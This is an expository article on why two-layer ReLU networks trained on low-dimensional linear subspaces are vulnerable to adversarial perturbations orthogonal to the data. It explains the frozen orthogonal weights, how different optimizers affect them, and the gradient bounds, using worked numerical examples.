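# Two-layer ReLU networks trained on low-dimensional subspaces: vulnerability to perturbations orthogonal to the data

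## What does it mean for a network to be vulnerable orthogonally to its data?

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that makes a classifier give the wrong label. In image recognition, the usual example, changing a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small to notice can make a neural network mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported this in deep networks and named the altered images "adversarial examples". They found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. The direction of the change mattered much more than its size. When they added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that the digits were hardly readable, about half of the images still got the right label. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as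 large reduced the accuracy to zero.

The problem persists after more than a decade of attempted fixes. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) describe a standard network for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) that labels 94.78% of test images correctly. Its accuracy falls to 0% when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range.

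Researchers have not settled why ordinary training produces networks like this. One possible explanation is that photographs occupy only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel arrays, so a training set leaves most directions in that space unexplored, and a network's behaviour in those directions may be close to arbitrary. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied a simple version of this idea, in which the training inputs lie exactly in a linear subspace and the network has two layers. They were motivated partly by experiments in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir and Melamed, 2021), where the boundary between classes ended up very close to the training images. They proved that training in their simplified setting leaves the network sensitive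 to small changes perpendicular to the data.

### Seven points on a line

In one experiment, Melamed and colleagues used seven points in the plane, evenly spaced along the line y = x from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). Each point is an input with two coordinates, so the input dimension d is 2. Suppose the three points to the upper right have the label +1 and the three to the lower left have the label −1. We set aside the middle point for now because it lies at the origin, which causes a small difficulty.

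All seven inputs lie on one line through the origin, and that line is the data subspace. In general, the data subspace P is a linear subspace (flat and passing through the origin) of dimension d − ℓ that contains every training input. The other ℓ dimensions form the orthogonal complement P⊥, the set of all vectors perpendicular to everything in P. In the picture, ℓ = 1 and P⊥ is the line along (1, −1). Any input splits uniquely into a part in P and a part in P⊥, and for a training input the part in P⊥ is zero.

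A dataset can have far more than one orthogonal direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so if those images lay in a subspace of dimension 100 (real images fit a subspace only roughly), there would be 2,972 independent orthogonal directions. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, call this number the codimension and argue that a larger codimension gives an attacker more directions in which to leave the data. Many papers call these directions "off-manifold", where a manifold is a surface that may be curved.

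### The network and its two gradients

A two-layer ReLU network turns an input x into a single number:

N(x) = Σ u_i ReLU(w_i · x), summed over i = 1, …, m.

The network has m hidden neurons, where m is called the width. Neuron i has a weight vector w_i with d entries. It computes the dot product w_i · x and applies ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative values with zero. The network's output N(x) is the sum of these results, each multiplied by its neuron's output weight u_i. The sign of N(x) is the predicted label, and the points where N(x) = 0 form the decision boundary. A neuron is active at x if w_i · x is non-negative, and k is the number of active neurons.

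The word "gradient" has two meanings in this subject, and it pays to keep them apart. The gradient with respect to the weights describes how the output changes when the weights move and the input stays put. Training uses that one. The gradient with respect to the input describes how the output changes when x moves and the weights stay put, which is what matters to an attacker. For this network the input gradient has a simple form: add up u_i w_i over the active neurons. (Inactive neurons contribute nothing, because a small change in x leaves their output at zero.)

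The length of the input gradient's projection onto P⊥ measures how steeply the network's output N(x) changes in directions orthogonal to the data. Dividing the size of N(x) by that steepness gives a first estimate of how far an attacker has to move x in those directions to change its label. The steepness may change along the way as neurons switch on and off, so Melamed and colleagues treat a large gradient as an indication of vulnerability and prove separately that a perturbation exists.

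### Training

Gradient descent starts with random weights and repeatedly updates them. Each update is θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η∇L(θ_{t−1}) (Vardi, 2022, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*), where θ is the vector of trainable weights, L is the loss (a measure of how badly the network does on the training set) and η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same update but computes the gradient from a random part of the training set.

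For an input x with label y, either +1 or −1, let q = y · N(x). A positive q means the prediction is correct, and the larger it is, the further the output is from zero. The logistic loss on that input is log(1 + e^(−q)), which is about 0.69 at q = 0 and about 0.007 at q = 5, and never reaches zero. Its slope is −1/(1 + e^q), which is −0.5 at q = 0 but about −0.00005 at q = 10. So once the network labels an input correctly with a large enough q, further training on that input barely changes the weights.

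The margin is the smallest value of y · N(x) over the training set. It measures the network's outputs, not distances in input space. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) defines the "robustness margin" as the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction on some training input. Doubling every w_i doubles the margin but leaves the robustness margin unchanged, because the decision boundary stays in place.

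Under standard initialization, the starting value of each coordinate of each w_i is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance 1/d. When d is large, each weight vector then has length close to 1, and if the coordinates of x are of size about 1, so is w_i · x. Melamed and colleagues call this Kaiming initialization, after Kaiming He, whose 2015 paper with Zhang and colleagues, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, uses variance 2/n for a layer with n inputs. The derivation in that paper gives 1/n for the first layer, where no ReLU comes before the weights, but He and colleagues kept the factor of 2 there for simplicity. The difference is unimportant here because it only changes the size of each initial weight by a factor of √2.

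### Two networks that agree on every training point

Back to the seven points. Write (a, b) for the coordinates of an input, and consider two tiny networks, each with two hidden neurons and output weights +1/√2 and −1/√2. In both networks the second weight vector is the negative of the first. Network A has w_1 = (1, 1)/√2, and network B has w_1 = (−3, 5)/√2. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, the formulas collapse:

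- Network A: N(a, b) = (a + b)/2
- Network B: N(a, b) = (5b − 3a)/2

On the line, where a = b, both networks output exactly a. They therefore agree on all seven points, and they have the same loss and the same margin of 1/3 on the six labelled points. We can't tell them apart by their training performance.

Moving the input (1, 1) perpendicularly off the line gives (1 + c, 1 − c). Network A outputs 1 however large c is. Network B outputs 1 − 4c, which is zero at c = 1/4 and negative beyond it, so moving the input just past (1.25, 0.75), a distance of about 0.35, changes B's label. To change the label by moving along the line, an attacker would have to reach the origin, a distance of 1.41. A's input gradient is (0.5, 0.5), which lies entirely in P. B's is (−1.5, 2.5), and its projection onto P⊥ has length 2.83. Dividing the output, 1, by 2.83 gives the same distance of 0.35. This calculation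 is exact here because both networks compute linear functions. The robustness margins are 0.47 for A and 0.11 for B, although the output margins are equal.

The two networks differ in their orthogonal weights ŵ_i, the projections of the weight vectors w_i onto P⊥. These are zero for A, while B has ŵ_1 = (−4, 4)/√2, which has length 4. Every training input x has no component in P⊥, so ŵ_i · x = 0 and the orthogonal weights don't affect the outputs on the training data.

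B is an exaggerated example. Standard initialization in two dimensions gives orthogonal weights with a typical size of about 0.7, and the resulting vulnerability would not be alarming. With realistic weights, the effect becomes severe only in high dimension, where inputs are much longer than the perturbations that change their labels. Still, the example shows that the vulnerability requires neither depth nor complicated curvature in the decision boundary. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) noted that people often considered adversarial examples a flaw of deep networks in particular, "even though linear classifiers have the same problem".

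The middle of the seven points is at the origin, where a network without bias terms (constants added to each neuron's input) outputs zero whatever its weights are, so it cannot label that point. Such a network also has to give the same label to every point on the same side of the origin along the line. Melamed and colleagues used biases in the seven-point experiment, which removes both restrictions, but their theorems are about networks without them. Appending a constant coordinate 1 to every input narrows this gap, because it has the same effect as giving the hidden neurons biases. The seven inputs become (a, a, 1) and lie in a plane through the origin of three-dimensional space. The only direction perpendicular to that plane is (1, −1, 0), the same one as before.

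### Why an orthogonal label change is an error

When a perturbation changes a network's label, it is fair to ask whether the new label might be right. For orthogonal perturbations the answer comes from Pythagoras. Let x be an input in P, let z be a perturbation in P⊥, and let x′ be any other point in P. Then

‖x + z − x′‖² = ‖x − x′‖² + ‖z‖².

The perturbed input is further from every possible data point, of either class, than x was. The squared distances all grow by the same amount, so the nearest examples stay the same, and nothing in the data justifies the new label. In the picture, moving (1, 1) to (1.25, 0.75) increases its distance to the closest −1 example from 1.89 to 1.92.

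Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, give an example of such an image, a handwritten 5 with slight changes to the background pixels. Any person would still read it as a 5, but the network labels it a 3. They compare the boundary a person would draw, which exists for all images, with the boundary the network has learned. Away from the data, the network's boundary is only extrapolation, so there is no reason for the two to match.

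Melamed and colleagues argue that an orthogonal perturbation of any size should not change the label. This is convincing for the small perturbations in their theorems, but goes a bit far for very large ones. A point a thousand units off the line isn't a plausible member of either class, so arguing about its correct label seems pointless.

A perturbation inside P, by contrast, can change the true label. Moving (1/3, 1/3) along the line by 0.94 takes it to (−1/3, −1/3), a genuine example of the class −1, so a network that changes its label on the way is right to do so. A perturbation within the data should therefore be called adversarial only if the true label stays the same, and Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) include this condition in their definition in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They find such cases in image data, but regard them as ordinary generalization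 errors, the sort a network also makes on unaltered test images. Haldar and colleagues expect a network with enough training data to follow the true boundary reasonably well within the data, so a perturbation that changes its label there would tend to change a person's answer too. Neither argument justifies a label change caused by an orthogonal perturbation, and more training points on the same line would not provide any examples off it.

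### The setting of Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi

The theorems concern the network N(x) above, without biases. The first-layer weights begin at standard initialization. Each output weight u_i is set randomly to +1/√m or −1/√m. It would more usually be drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√m, but Melamed and colleagues fix its size to make the analysis easier. Training changes only the first layer, by gradient descent or SGD on the logistic loss, and every training input lies in a linear subspace P of dimension d − ℓ. Melamed and colleagues measure a perturbation by its Euclidean length, whereas the CIFAR-10 figures above are for perturbations limited at each pixel separately.

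The results of Melamed and colleagues are unusual in assuming nothing about the number of training points or their arrangement within P. They also apply to any input in P, including ones the network never trained on. An earlier theorem on trained networks, by Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), requires a limited number of training points that are nearly perpendicular to one another. It describes only the outcome of infinitely long training and applies only to perturbations of the training points themselves.

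Other theoretical work avoids assumptions about data by studying networks with random weights. For instance, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that random convolutional networks have adversarial examples at a distance of about ‖x‖/√d from an input x. This result applies to networks before training, and training might in principle remove these adversarial examples. In the subspace setting, however, part of the network stays random even after training, so tools for random weights still apply to that part.

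Melamed and colleagues derive three main results from this, each holding with high probability over the random initialization. At any input in P, the trained network's input gradient has a large component in P⊥ when a sizeable share of the neurons is active and a sizeable share of the d dimensions is orthogonal to the data. If ℓ is sufficiently larger than the width m, perturbations along a single direction in P⊥ can change the label of many different inputs, with the length and sign adjusted to each input. Starting from smaller weights, or penalizing large weights during training, makes the gradient's component in P⊥ smaller.

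## Why does gradient training leave some weights at their random starting values?

As with networks A and B, the orthogonal weights ŵ_i don't affect a network's outputs at points of P, so they don't affect the training loss either. The gradient of the loss therefore has no component in P⊥, and gradient descent never changes ŵ_i.

Writing the gradient out shows how little this depends on the details. Let the training inputs be x_1, …, x_r with labels y_1, …, y_r, and let q_j = y_j · N(x_j). The gradient of the total logistic loss with respect to w_i is

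−Σ s_j a_ij y_j u_i x_j, summed over j = 1, …, r.

Here s_j = 1/(1 + e^(q_j)) comes from the slope of the loss, and a_ij is 1 if neuron i is active at x_j and 0 if not. Each x_j is multiplied by a number, so the gradient is a sum of multiples of training inputs. These all lie in P, so the gradient's projection onto P⊥ is zero. This argument doesn't depend on the current weights, so it applies at every step. Melamed and colleagues prove the result this way. A different loss function would only change the numbers s_j, and SGD only leaves some terms out of the sum.

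Strictly speaking, the span of the training inputs, meaning the set of all sums of their multiples, determines the directions in which the weights can change. A thousand CIFAR-10 images span at most 1,000 of the 3,072 dimensions, so training on them leaves the weights unchanged in at least 2,072 directions, whatever the images look like. New photographs would have components in those directions, though, whereas the theorems of Melamed and colleagues are about inputs inside P.

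This result also depends on P passing through the origin. In one experiment, Melamed and colleagues placed 25 points on a flat grid at height z = 0.5 in three-dimensional space. Those points span the whole space, so training changes the weights on z. Each step changes a neuron's weight on z by half as much as it changes the neuron's bias.

### Two steps by hand

Take two training points on the line y = x, namely (1, 1) with label +1 and (−1, −1) with label −1. The network has two hidden neurons, with output weights u_1 = 1/√2 and u_2 = −1/√2, and the step size is 1.

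| | w_1 | w_2 | N(1, 1) | N(−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1.00, −0.40) | (−0.50, 0.30) | 0.42 | −0.14 |
| After one step | (1.28, −0.12) | (−0.83, −0.03) | 0.82 | −0.61 |
| After two steps | (1.50, 0.10) | (−1.08, −0.28) | 1.13 | −0.96 |

Neuron 1 is active only at (1, 1), where q = 0.42. This gives s = 0.40, so the update adds 0.40 × 0.71 × (1, 1) to w_1, or 0.28 to each coordinate. Neuron 2 is active only at (−1, −1), and the same calculation subtracts 0.33 from each coordinate of w_2. The next step adds 0.22 to each coordinate of w_1 and subtracts 0.25 from each coordinate of w_2.

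The two coordinates of every training input are equal, so each training step changes both coordinates of a weight vector by the same amount. The difference between the weight vector's coordinates stays at 1.40 for w_1 and −0.80 for w_2. The projections orthogonal to the data therefore stay at ŵ_1 = (0.70, −0.70) and ŵ_2 = (−0.40, 0.40), while the output at (1, 1) more than doubles.

### Turning the subspace onto the axes

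In this example ŵ_1 involves both coordinates of w_1, which is awkward. If the data lay along the horizontal axis, the orthogonal weight would be just the second coordinate. Melamed and colleagues show that we can always assume the data is similarly aligned, with P spanned by the first d − ℓ coordinate axes.

Let R be a rotation that carries P onto those axes. The original network trains on the inputs x_j from starting weights w_i, and a rotated network trains on the inputs Rx_j from starting weights Rw_i. Rotations preserve dot products, so Rw_i · Rx_j = w_i · x_j. Both networks therefore have the same active neurons, outputs and s_j, and their gradients differ only in that Rx_j replaces x_j. Each step of the rotated network is R times the original network's step, so its weights remain R times the original weights after any number of steps. If a perturbation z changes the original network's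 label at x, then Rz, which has the same length, changes the rotated network's label at Rx.

Under standard initialization, Rw_i is as likely a starting point as w_i, because the density of a Gaussian with equal variance in every coordinate depends only on the length of the vector. So if an orthogonal perturbation of length c exists with probability p in the rotated problem, one exists with the same probability in the original problem.

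Rotating the example 45 degrees clockwise makes w_1 equal to (0.42, −0.99) at the start, (0.82, −0.99) after one step and (1.13, −0.99) after two, so the second coordinate stays at its starting value.

With ℓ orthogonal directions, the last ℓ coordinates of each weight vector stay frozen. Each is an independent Gaussian draw with variance 1/d, after training just as before it. These draws are also independent of everything that training does to the other coordinates, since they never enter the calculation, and they have no influence on which neurons are active at a point of P. This is what lets Melamed and colleagues apply tools for random networks to a trained one. (Weights drawn uniformly from an interval would freeze too, but their distribution in P⊥ would depend on the angle between P and the axes.)

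### An earlier and more general version

The frozen weights were already known. He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, described them in March 2022, about a year before Melamed and colleagues. (This is Juncai He, not the Kaiming He of the initialization.)

The simplest case is linear regression. Let an input be (p, z), where p is its coordinates within the data subspace P and z is its coordinates orthogonal to P. The model is f(p, z) = w_P · p + w_⊥ · z. Every training input has z = 0, so w_⊥ doesn't affect the loss, and any value of w_⊥ fits the data equally well once w_P takes its best value. The gradient of the loss with respect to w_⊥ is therefore zero, and gradient descent leaves w_⊥ at its starting value. Since w_⊥ is also the model's input gradient in the orthogonal directions, the random initialization determines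 the trained model's sensitivity in those directions.

For linear models, the underlying observation appeared even earlier, in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017), which pointed out that every gradient of the least-squares loss lies in the span of the training inputs. If training starts from zero, w_⊥ therefore stays at zero, and the result is the shortest weight vector that fits the data.

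He, Tsai and Ward then prove that the first-layer orthogonal weights stay at their initial values in ReLU networks of any depth, even when every layer and bias is trained. By the chain rule, the gradient for a first-layer neuron's weights is again a sum of training inputs, each multiplied by a number. The later layers affect only those numbers, so the gradient still lies in the data subspace.

This argument holds only if each first-layer neuron receives the whole input. A neuron in a convolutional network receives only a small patch of the image, so its gradient is a sum of multiples of patches. A patch of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, for example, has 27 coordinates. The patches in an ordinary photograph collection will almost certainly span all 27 dimensions, in which case none of these weights are frozen, even if the full images lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

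He, Tsai and Ward also demonstrate this on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained a classifier with a fully connected first layer to 98.14% test accuracy and found the direction in which the images vary least. The variance in the most variable direction was about 5 × 10^16 times larger, so the variance in this one is effectively zero. Some pixels near the edges are black in every training image. They then changed the trained first-layer weights along this direction and recorded the network's output for the digit 2 on an image of a 2. The output stayed the same however much they changed the weights, unless they also moved the image along the same direction.

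This confirms that the data don't constrain these weights. However, He, Tsai and Ward chose the size of the weight change, so the demonstration doesn't measure how sensitive the network was when these weights had their initial values.

### Which training methods keep the weights frozen

Momentum methods replace the current gradient with a weighted sum of past gradients. This sum still lies in P, so the orthogonal weights don't change. Weight decay does change them, because it shrinks every weight. Noise in the data's orthogonal coordinates also changes them, because the inputs then no longer lie in P.

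Adam, the default optimizer in much of deep learning, divides a running average of each coordinate's gradient by the square root of a running average of that coordinate's squared gradient. Coordinates with small gradients thus move about as fast as coordinates with large ones, and this rescaling can turn a step that lies in P into one that doesn't.

When the data lie on the line y = x, Adam leaves the component of the weights orthogonal to the line unchanged, because both coordinates have the same gradient and Adam rescales them equally. On the line y = 2x, every gradient has the form (g, 2g). Adam's running average of the gradient is 2 times as large for the second coordinate as for the first, and its running average of the squared gradient is 4 times as large. Adam divides the first average by the square root of the second, so these factors cancel. Apart from the effect of a tiny constant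 that prevents division by zero, every step points along (1, 1) or (−1, −1) rather than along (1, 2). The orthogonal component of the weights therefore moves one third as far as the component along the line.

A result of Wilson and colleagues gives the weights that training converges to in linear regression. Suppose a linear model starts from zero weights and is trained on the inputs (1, 2) and (−1, −2), with targets 1 and −1. Gradient descent converges to (1/5, 2/5), which lies on the line through the inputs, and Adam converges to (1/3, 1/3). Both models fit the data perfectly, but training with Adam makes the model sensitive to perturbations orthogonal to the data, which it wasn't at the start.

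Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, observed a weight staying at its starting value in a three-dimensional linear model. Their inputs lay in the plane perpendicular to (1, −2, 1), and the weight along (1, −2, 1) started at 0.02. It stayed at 0.02 under gradient descent, but it grew for a while and never returned under sign gradient descent, a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each coordinate's gradient. They measured vulnerability by the squared length of the weight vector, which was 1.146 times as large under sign gradient descent as under gradient descent. The weights within the plane contribute 5² + 10² = 125 to the squared length, so the orthogonal weight must have reached about 4.3. Adam behaved similarly.

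Ma and colleagues also compared deep networks trained with SGD and Adam on seven image datasets. The SGD-trained networks were more accurate on perturbed images in every case. On CIFAR-10, their accuracy averaged 63.2% over three kinds of perturbation, compared with 57.7% for the Adam-trained networks. This fits the linear analysis, but Adam differs from SGD in other ways too, so orthogonal weights may explain only part of the gap, or none of it.

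If P is aligned with the axes, Adam keeps the orthogonal weights frozen, because the gradient in each orthogonal coordinate is exactly zero and rescaling zero gives zero. A pixel that is black (zero) in every training image is one such coordinate. But the rotation argument fails for Adam, so we can't assume this alignment without loss of generality. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) trained two-layer ReLU networks with fixed output weights and found that rotating a dataset by less than six degrees changed the decision boundary Adam learned from a bent curve to a straight line. The boundary from gradient descent rotated with the data.

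Any method that respects rotations and uses only the current gradient keeps these weights frozen. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) studies a different rotation, between the two factors of a matrix product, but the same algebra applies here. Let G be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the first-layer neurons. Any such method's update must have the form HG, where the matrix H depends only on GGᵀ. Each row of HG is a linear combination of the rows of G, which all lie in P, so it lies in P too. The same reasoning covers Muon, a newer optimizer that acts on whole weight matrices, because it applies an update of this form to a weighted sum of past gradients.

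### How later layers change the effect of frozen weights

Melamed and colleagues keep the output weights u_i constant in their theorems, so an active neuron always contributes the same vector, u_i ŵ_i, to the input gradient in P⊥. If the later layers also train, ŵ_i stays at its starting value, but the factor that multiplies it changes.

He, Tsai and Ward analyse this for deep linear networks, which have L layers of weights and no ReLU between them. Such a network still computes a linear function w_P · p + w_⊥ · z, but w_⊥ is now the product of the frozen first-layer weights and the L − 1 layers above them. They assume very small steps and starting weights of matching size in successive layers. Under these assumptions, training never changes the direction of w_⊥, and their equations imply that its length is proportional to ‖w‖^(1 − 1/L), where w is the whole vector (w_P, w_⊥), because each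 layer has size ‖w‖^(1/L) and L − 1 of them multiply the frozen weights. With a single layer the exponent is zero, so the length of w_⊥ stays fixed, as in linear regression.

So the orthogonal sensitivity grows if training makes w longer, and shrinks if training makes it shorter. He, Tsai and Ward prove bounds on the change in both cases, for training paths that don't cross from one regime into the other. To see the sizes involved, suppose that P has one dimension, that the best value of w_P is 2 and that the network has two layers:

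- Starting from w_P = 0.5 and w_⊥ = 0.5, training increases w_⊥ to 0.88.
- Starting from w_P = 4 and w_⊥ = 1, training decreases w_⊥ to 0.72.

Linear regression would have left w_⊥ at 0.5 and 1, so the extra layer makes the model more vulnerable in the first case and less vulnerable in the second. Networks usually start with small weights that must grow to fit the data, so the first case is more likely. Even then, w_P grows faster than w_⊥. The ratio of w_P to w_⊥, which determines how far an attacker must move an input to cancel the output, rises from 1 to 2.3, whereas with linear regression it would have reached 4.

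For deep ReLU networks, He, Tsai and Ward give only an upper bound on how much an orthogonal perturbation can change the output. This bound contains the product of the sizes of the later layers, so training can raise or lower it. They also note that a narrow later layer doesn't reliably filter out the effect of the frozen weights, because the training data contain no orthogonal component from which that layer could learn to do so.

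## How steep is the trained network in the orthogonal directions?

With fixed output weights, the frozen weights determine the network's orthogonal steepness almost completely. At an input x_0 in P, the input gradient is the sum of u_i w_i over the active neurons, so its projection onto P⊥ is

g = Σ u_i ŵ_i, summed over the active neurons.

Every ŵ_i in this sum still has its random starting value, and training affects g only by changing which neurons are active at x_0. Melamed and colleagues prove that g is rarely short. If k of the m neurons are active at x_0 after training, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the random initialization,

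‖g‖ ≥ √(kℓ/(2md)).

### The proof

The orthogonal weights affect neither training nor which neurons are active at x_0. So even given which neurons are active there, their orthogonal weights are still independent Gaussian vectors with variance 1/d in each of ℓ coordinates.

The proof needs this independence. If the active neurons at x_0 tended to be those whose vectors u_i ŵ_i point the same way, their sum would be much longer than usual. If they tended to be neurons whose vectors cancel, g could be close to zero.

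Each u_i is +1/√m or −1/√m. Changing the sign of a Gaussian vector with mean zero doesn't affect its distribution, so u_i ŵ_i is Gaussian with variance 1/(md) in each coordinate. Adding k such vectors gives a Gaussian vector with variance k/(md) in each coordinate. Its squared length is k/(md) times U, where U is the sum of the squares of ℓ independent standard Gaussians. U has a chi-squared distribution with mean ℓ, so ‖g‖ is typically close to √(kℓ/(md)).

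It remains to bound the chance that U is much smaller than its mean. The statisticians Laurent and Massart proved that, for any positive t, U is at most ℓ − 2√(ℓt) with probability at most e^(−t). Choosing t = ℓ/16 makes 2√(ℓt) equal to ℓ/2. So U exceeds ℓ/2 except with probability at most e^(−ℓ/16), and putting ℓ/2 in place of U gives the theorem. (The published proof gives the variance of the orthogonal weights as 1/√d at one point. This is a slip for 1/d, and the final bound is correct.)

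Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues had used the same independence argument for untrained networks in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021). There, whether a neuron is active at x depends only on the component of its weights along x, so the weights remain random in the other d − 1 directions. Training on data in P reduces the number of directions sure to stay random from d − 1 to ℓ, which is a small reduction if P has a low dimension.

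### How tight the bound is

Melamed and colleagues also prove an upper bound, for first-layer weights that start with any standard deviation β. With probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16),

‖g‖ ≤ β√(2kℓ/m).

The proof is the same except that it uses the other tail of the chi-squared distribution. U is at least ℓ + 2√(ℓt) + 2t with probability at most e^(−t), and for t = ℓ/16 this threshold is 1.625ℓ, which is below 2ℓ. The lower bound for general β is β√(kℓ/(2m)), so the two bounds differ by a factor of 2. Both are proportional to β, so smaller initial weights make the network less steep.

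Even this factor of 2 comes mostly from the choice of t. The standard deviation of U is √(2ℓ), which is about 5% of its mean when ℓ = 752, so U almost never comes near ℓ/2 or 2ℓ. A smaller t gives a bound closer to the typical value but increases the chance of failure.

### The two fractions

Apart from constants, the steepness is √(k/m) times √(ℓ/d), where k/m is the share of neurons active at x_0. The steepness grows only with the square root of this share because the vectors u_i ŵ_i point in random directions and mostly cancel. In a network with 1,000 neurons, 500 of them active, and nearly all directions orthogonal to the data, each active neuron contributes a vector of length about 0.03. If these vectors all pointed the same way, their sum would have length about 15, but with random directions it has length about 0.7. Doubling the number of neurons doubles the number of vectors in the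 sum but shortens each by a factor of √2, so the steepness doesn't depend on the width.

Before training, w_i · x_0 is as likely to be positive as negative, so about half of the neurons are active. Training can change this share, and the theorem uses the value of k after training. *Bug or Feature²* (Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons in several kinds of trained networks typically receive negative inputs 60% to 80% of the time, which would leave only 20% to 40% of neurons active. The paper attributes this to the weights drifting towards negative values early in training. This drift only occurs in layers whose inputs have already passed through an activation function such as ReLU, so it doesn't affect the first layer, which contains all the hidden neurons of a two-layer network. One half therefore remains a reasonable guess for k/m, and even a share of 20% would reduce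 the steepness by only a little over a third.

The second fraction, ℓ/d, is the share of dimensions orthogonal to the data. Each orthogonal direction adds k/(md) on average to the squared length of g. A lower-dimensional P leaves more such directions, and an attacker can combine the slopes along all of them in a single move. The table shows the effect for d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, with half of the neurons active. The last column gives the distance an input would have to move to reduce an output of 1 to 0 if the typical steepness stayed constant along the way.

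| Dimension of P | ℓ | Lower bound on ‖g‖ | Typical ‖g‖ | Move that cancels an output of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 776 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 14 |
| 706 | 78 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| 392 | 392 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 32 | 752 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 783 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.4 |

Most of the increase comes before P has shrunk to half of the space. Shrinking P from 392 dimensions to one raises the steepness by only about 40%. In the first row, the theorem also guarantees very little, because the bound may fail with probability up to e^(−8/16), or about 0.61.

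### A worked example

The row with ℓ = 752 corresponds to MNIST images projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace, which Melamed and colleagues used in one experiment. The lower bound is √(0.5 × 752/(2 × 784)) = 0.49, and the typical value is √2 times that, or 0.69. The standard deviation of ‖g‖ is only about 0.02, so values far from 0.69 are very unlikely.

If the network's output at x_0 is 1, a first estimate of how far the input must move to bring the output to zero is 1/0.69 = 1.4 in the typical case and 1/0.49 = 2.0 at the lower bound. If the coordinates of x_0 are of size 1, x_0 has length √784 = 28, so the move is 5% to 7% of the input's length. An attacker who spreads the move evenly over the pixels changes each one by 0.05 to 0.07.

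A steepness of 0.69 may not sound like much, so it helps to compare it with a direction inside P. Without biases, multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Moving x_0 straight towards the origin therefore reduces the output at a constant rate of 1/28, or 0.036 per unit of distance. The orthogonal steepness is about 19 times as large. (Other directions within P may be much steeper than the one towards the origin.)

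The distance is proportional to the output, so an output of 5 would require a move of about 7.2, which is a quarter of the input's length and no longer a small perturbation. The network's vulnerability therefore depends on how large its outputs become during training, as well as on the frozen weights.

The size of the move relative to the input also depends on the dimension. If k/m and ℓ/d stay the same, the steepness doesn't change as d grows, but the length of an input with coordinates of size 1 grows like √d. For a colour photograph with 224 × 224 pixels, d is 150,528 and the input's length is 388, so a move of 1.4 would be less than 0.4% of it. In experiments on untrained two-layer networks, Bubeck and colleagues found that the length of the input gradient was roughly constant in both the dimension and the width. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*,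 Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) proved that if an attacker can change every pixel by a fixed small amount, the first-order effect grows like √d for untrained deep networks of most common designs.

### One input at a time

The probability in the theorem is for a single input, chosen without looking at the orthogonal weights. The theorem doesn't rule out inputs in P where the active neurons' contributions cancel, and someone who knew those weights could search for one.

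For a finite list of inputs, we can add up the chances that the bound fails. In the example, the chance for one input is e^(−752/16), or about 4 × 10^(−21), so the chance that the bound fails for any of the 60,000 MNIST training images, projected onto the subspace, is below 10^(−15). With ℓ = 100, the chance for one image would be about 0.2%. The sum over 60,000 images would exceed 1, so it would not guarantee that the bound holds for all of them. We could still expect the bound to hold for at least 99.8% of the images, on average over initializations.

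P contains infinitely many inputs, but g depends only on which neurons are active, and a network with m neurons has at most 2^m possible sets of active neurons. With 60 neurons and ℓ = 752, the chance that the bound fails for at least one of these sets is below 0.5%, so it probably holds everywhere in P except at the rare inputs where some neuron's w_i · x is exactly zero and the gradient is undefined. With 1,000 neurons, 2^m is far too large for this argument to work.

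### Why a steep gradient is not yet an adversarial example

Because neurons switch on and off as an attacker moves away from x_0, the output may stop falling before it reaches zero.

This happens, for example, when the data lie on the horizontal axis and the network has three hidden neurons with weight vectors (1, 0), (0.2, −1) and (−1, 0) and output weights +1/√3, +1/√3 and −1/√3. The output is 0.69 at (1, 0), which we label +1, and −0.58 at (−1, 0), which we label −1. At (1, 0), the first two neurons are active and the orthogonal steepness is 0.58. At that slope, moving up by 1.2 would bring the output to zero. But the second neuron switches off after a move of only 0.2, and the output then stays at 0.58 however far up the point goes. Moving down only increases the output, so no orthogonal perturbation of (1, 0) changes its predicted label.

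To rule this out, we need to know how much the gradient changes along the way. Bubeck and colleagues give an inequality for this. Suppose an attacker takes a step along the input gradient that should change the output by c, according to the first-order estimate. The actual change differs from c by at most |c| times the largest relative change in the gradient within that distance. For example, if the gradient never changes by more than a tenth of its length, the estimate is accurate to within 10%.

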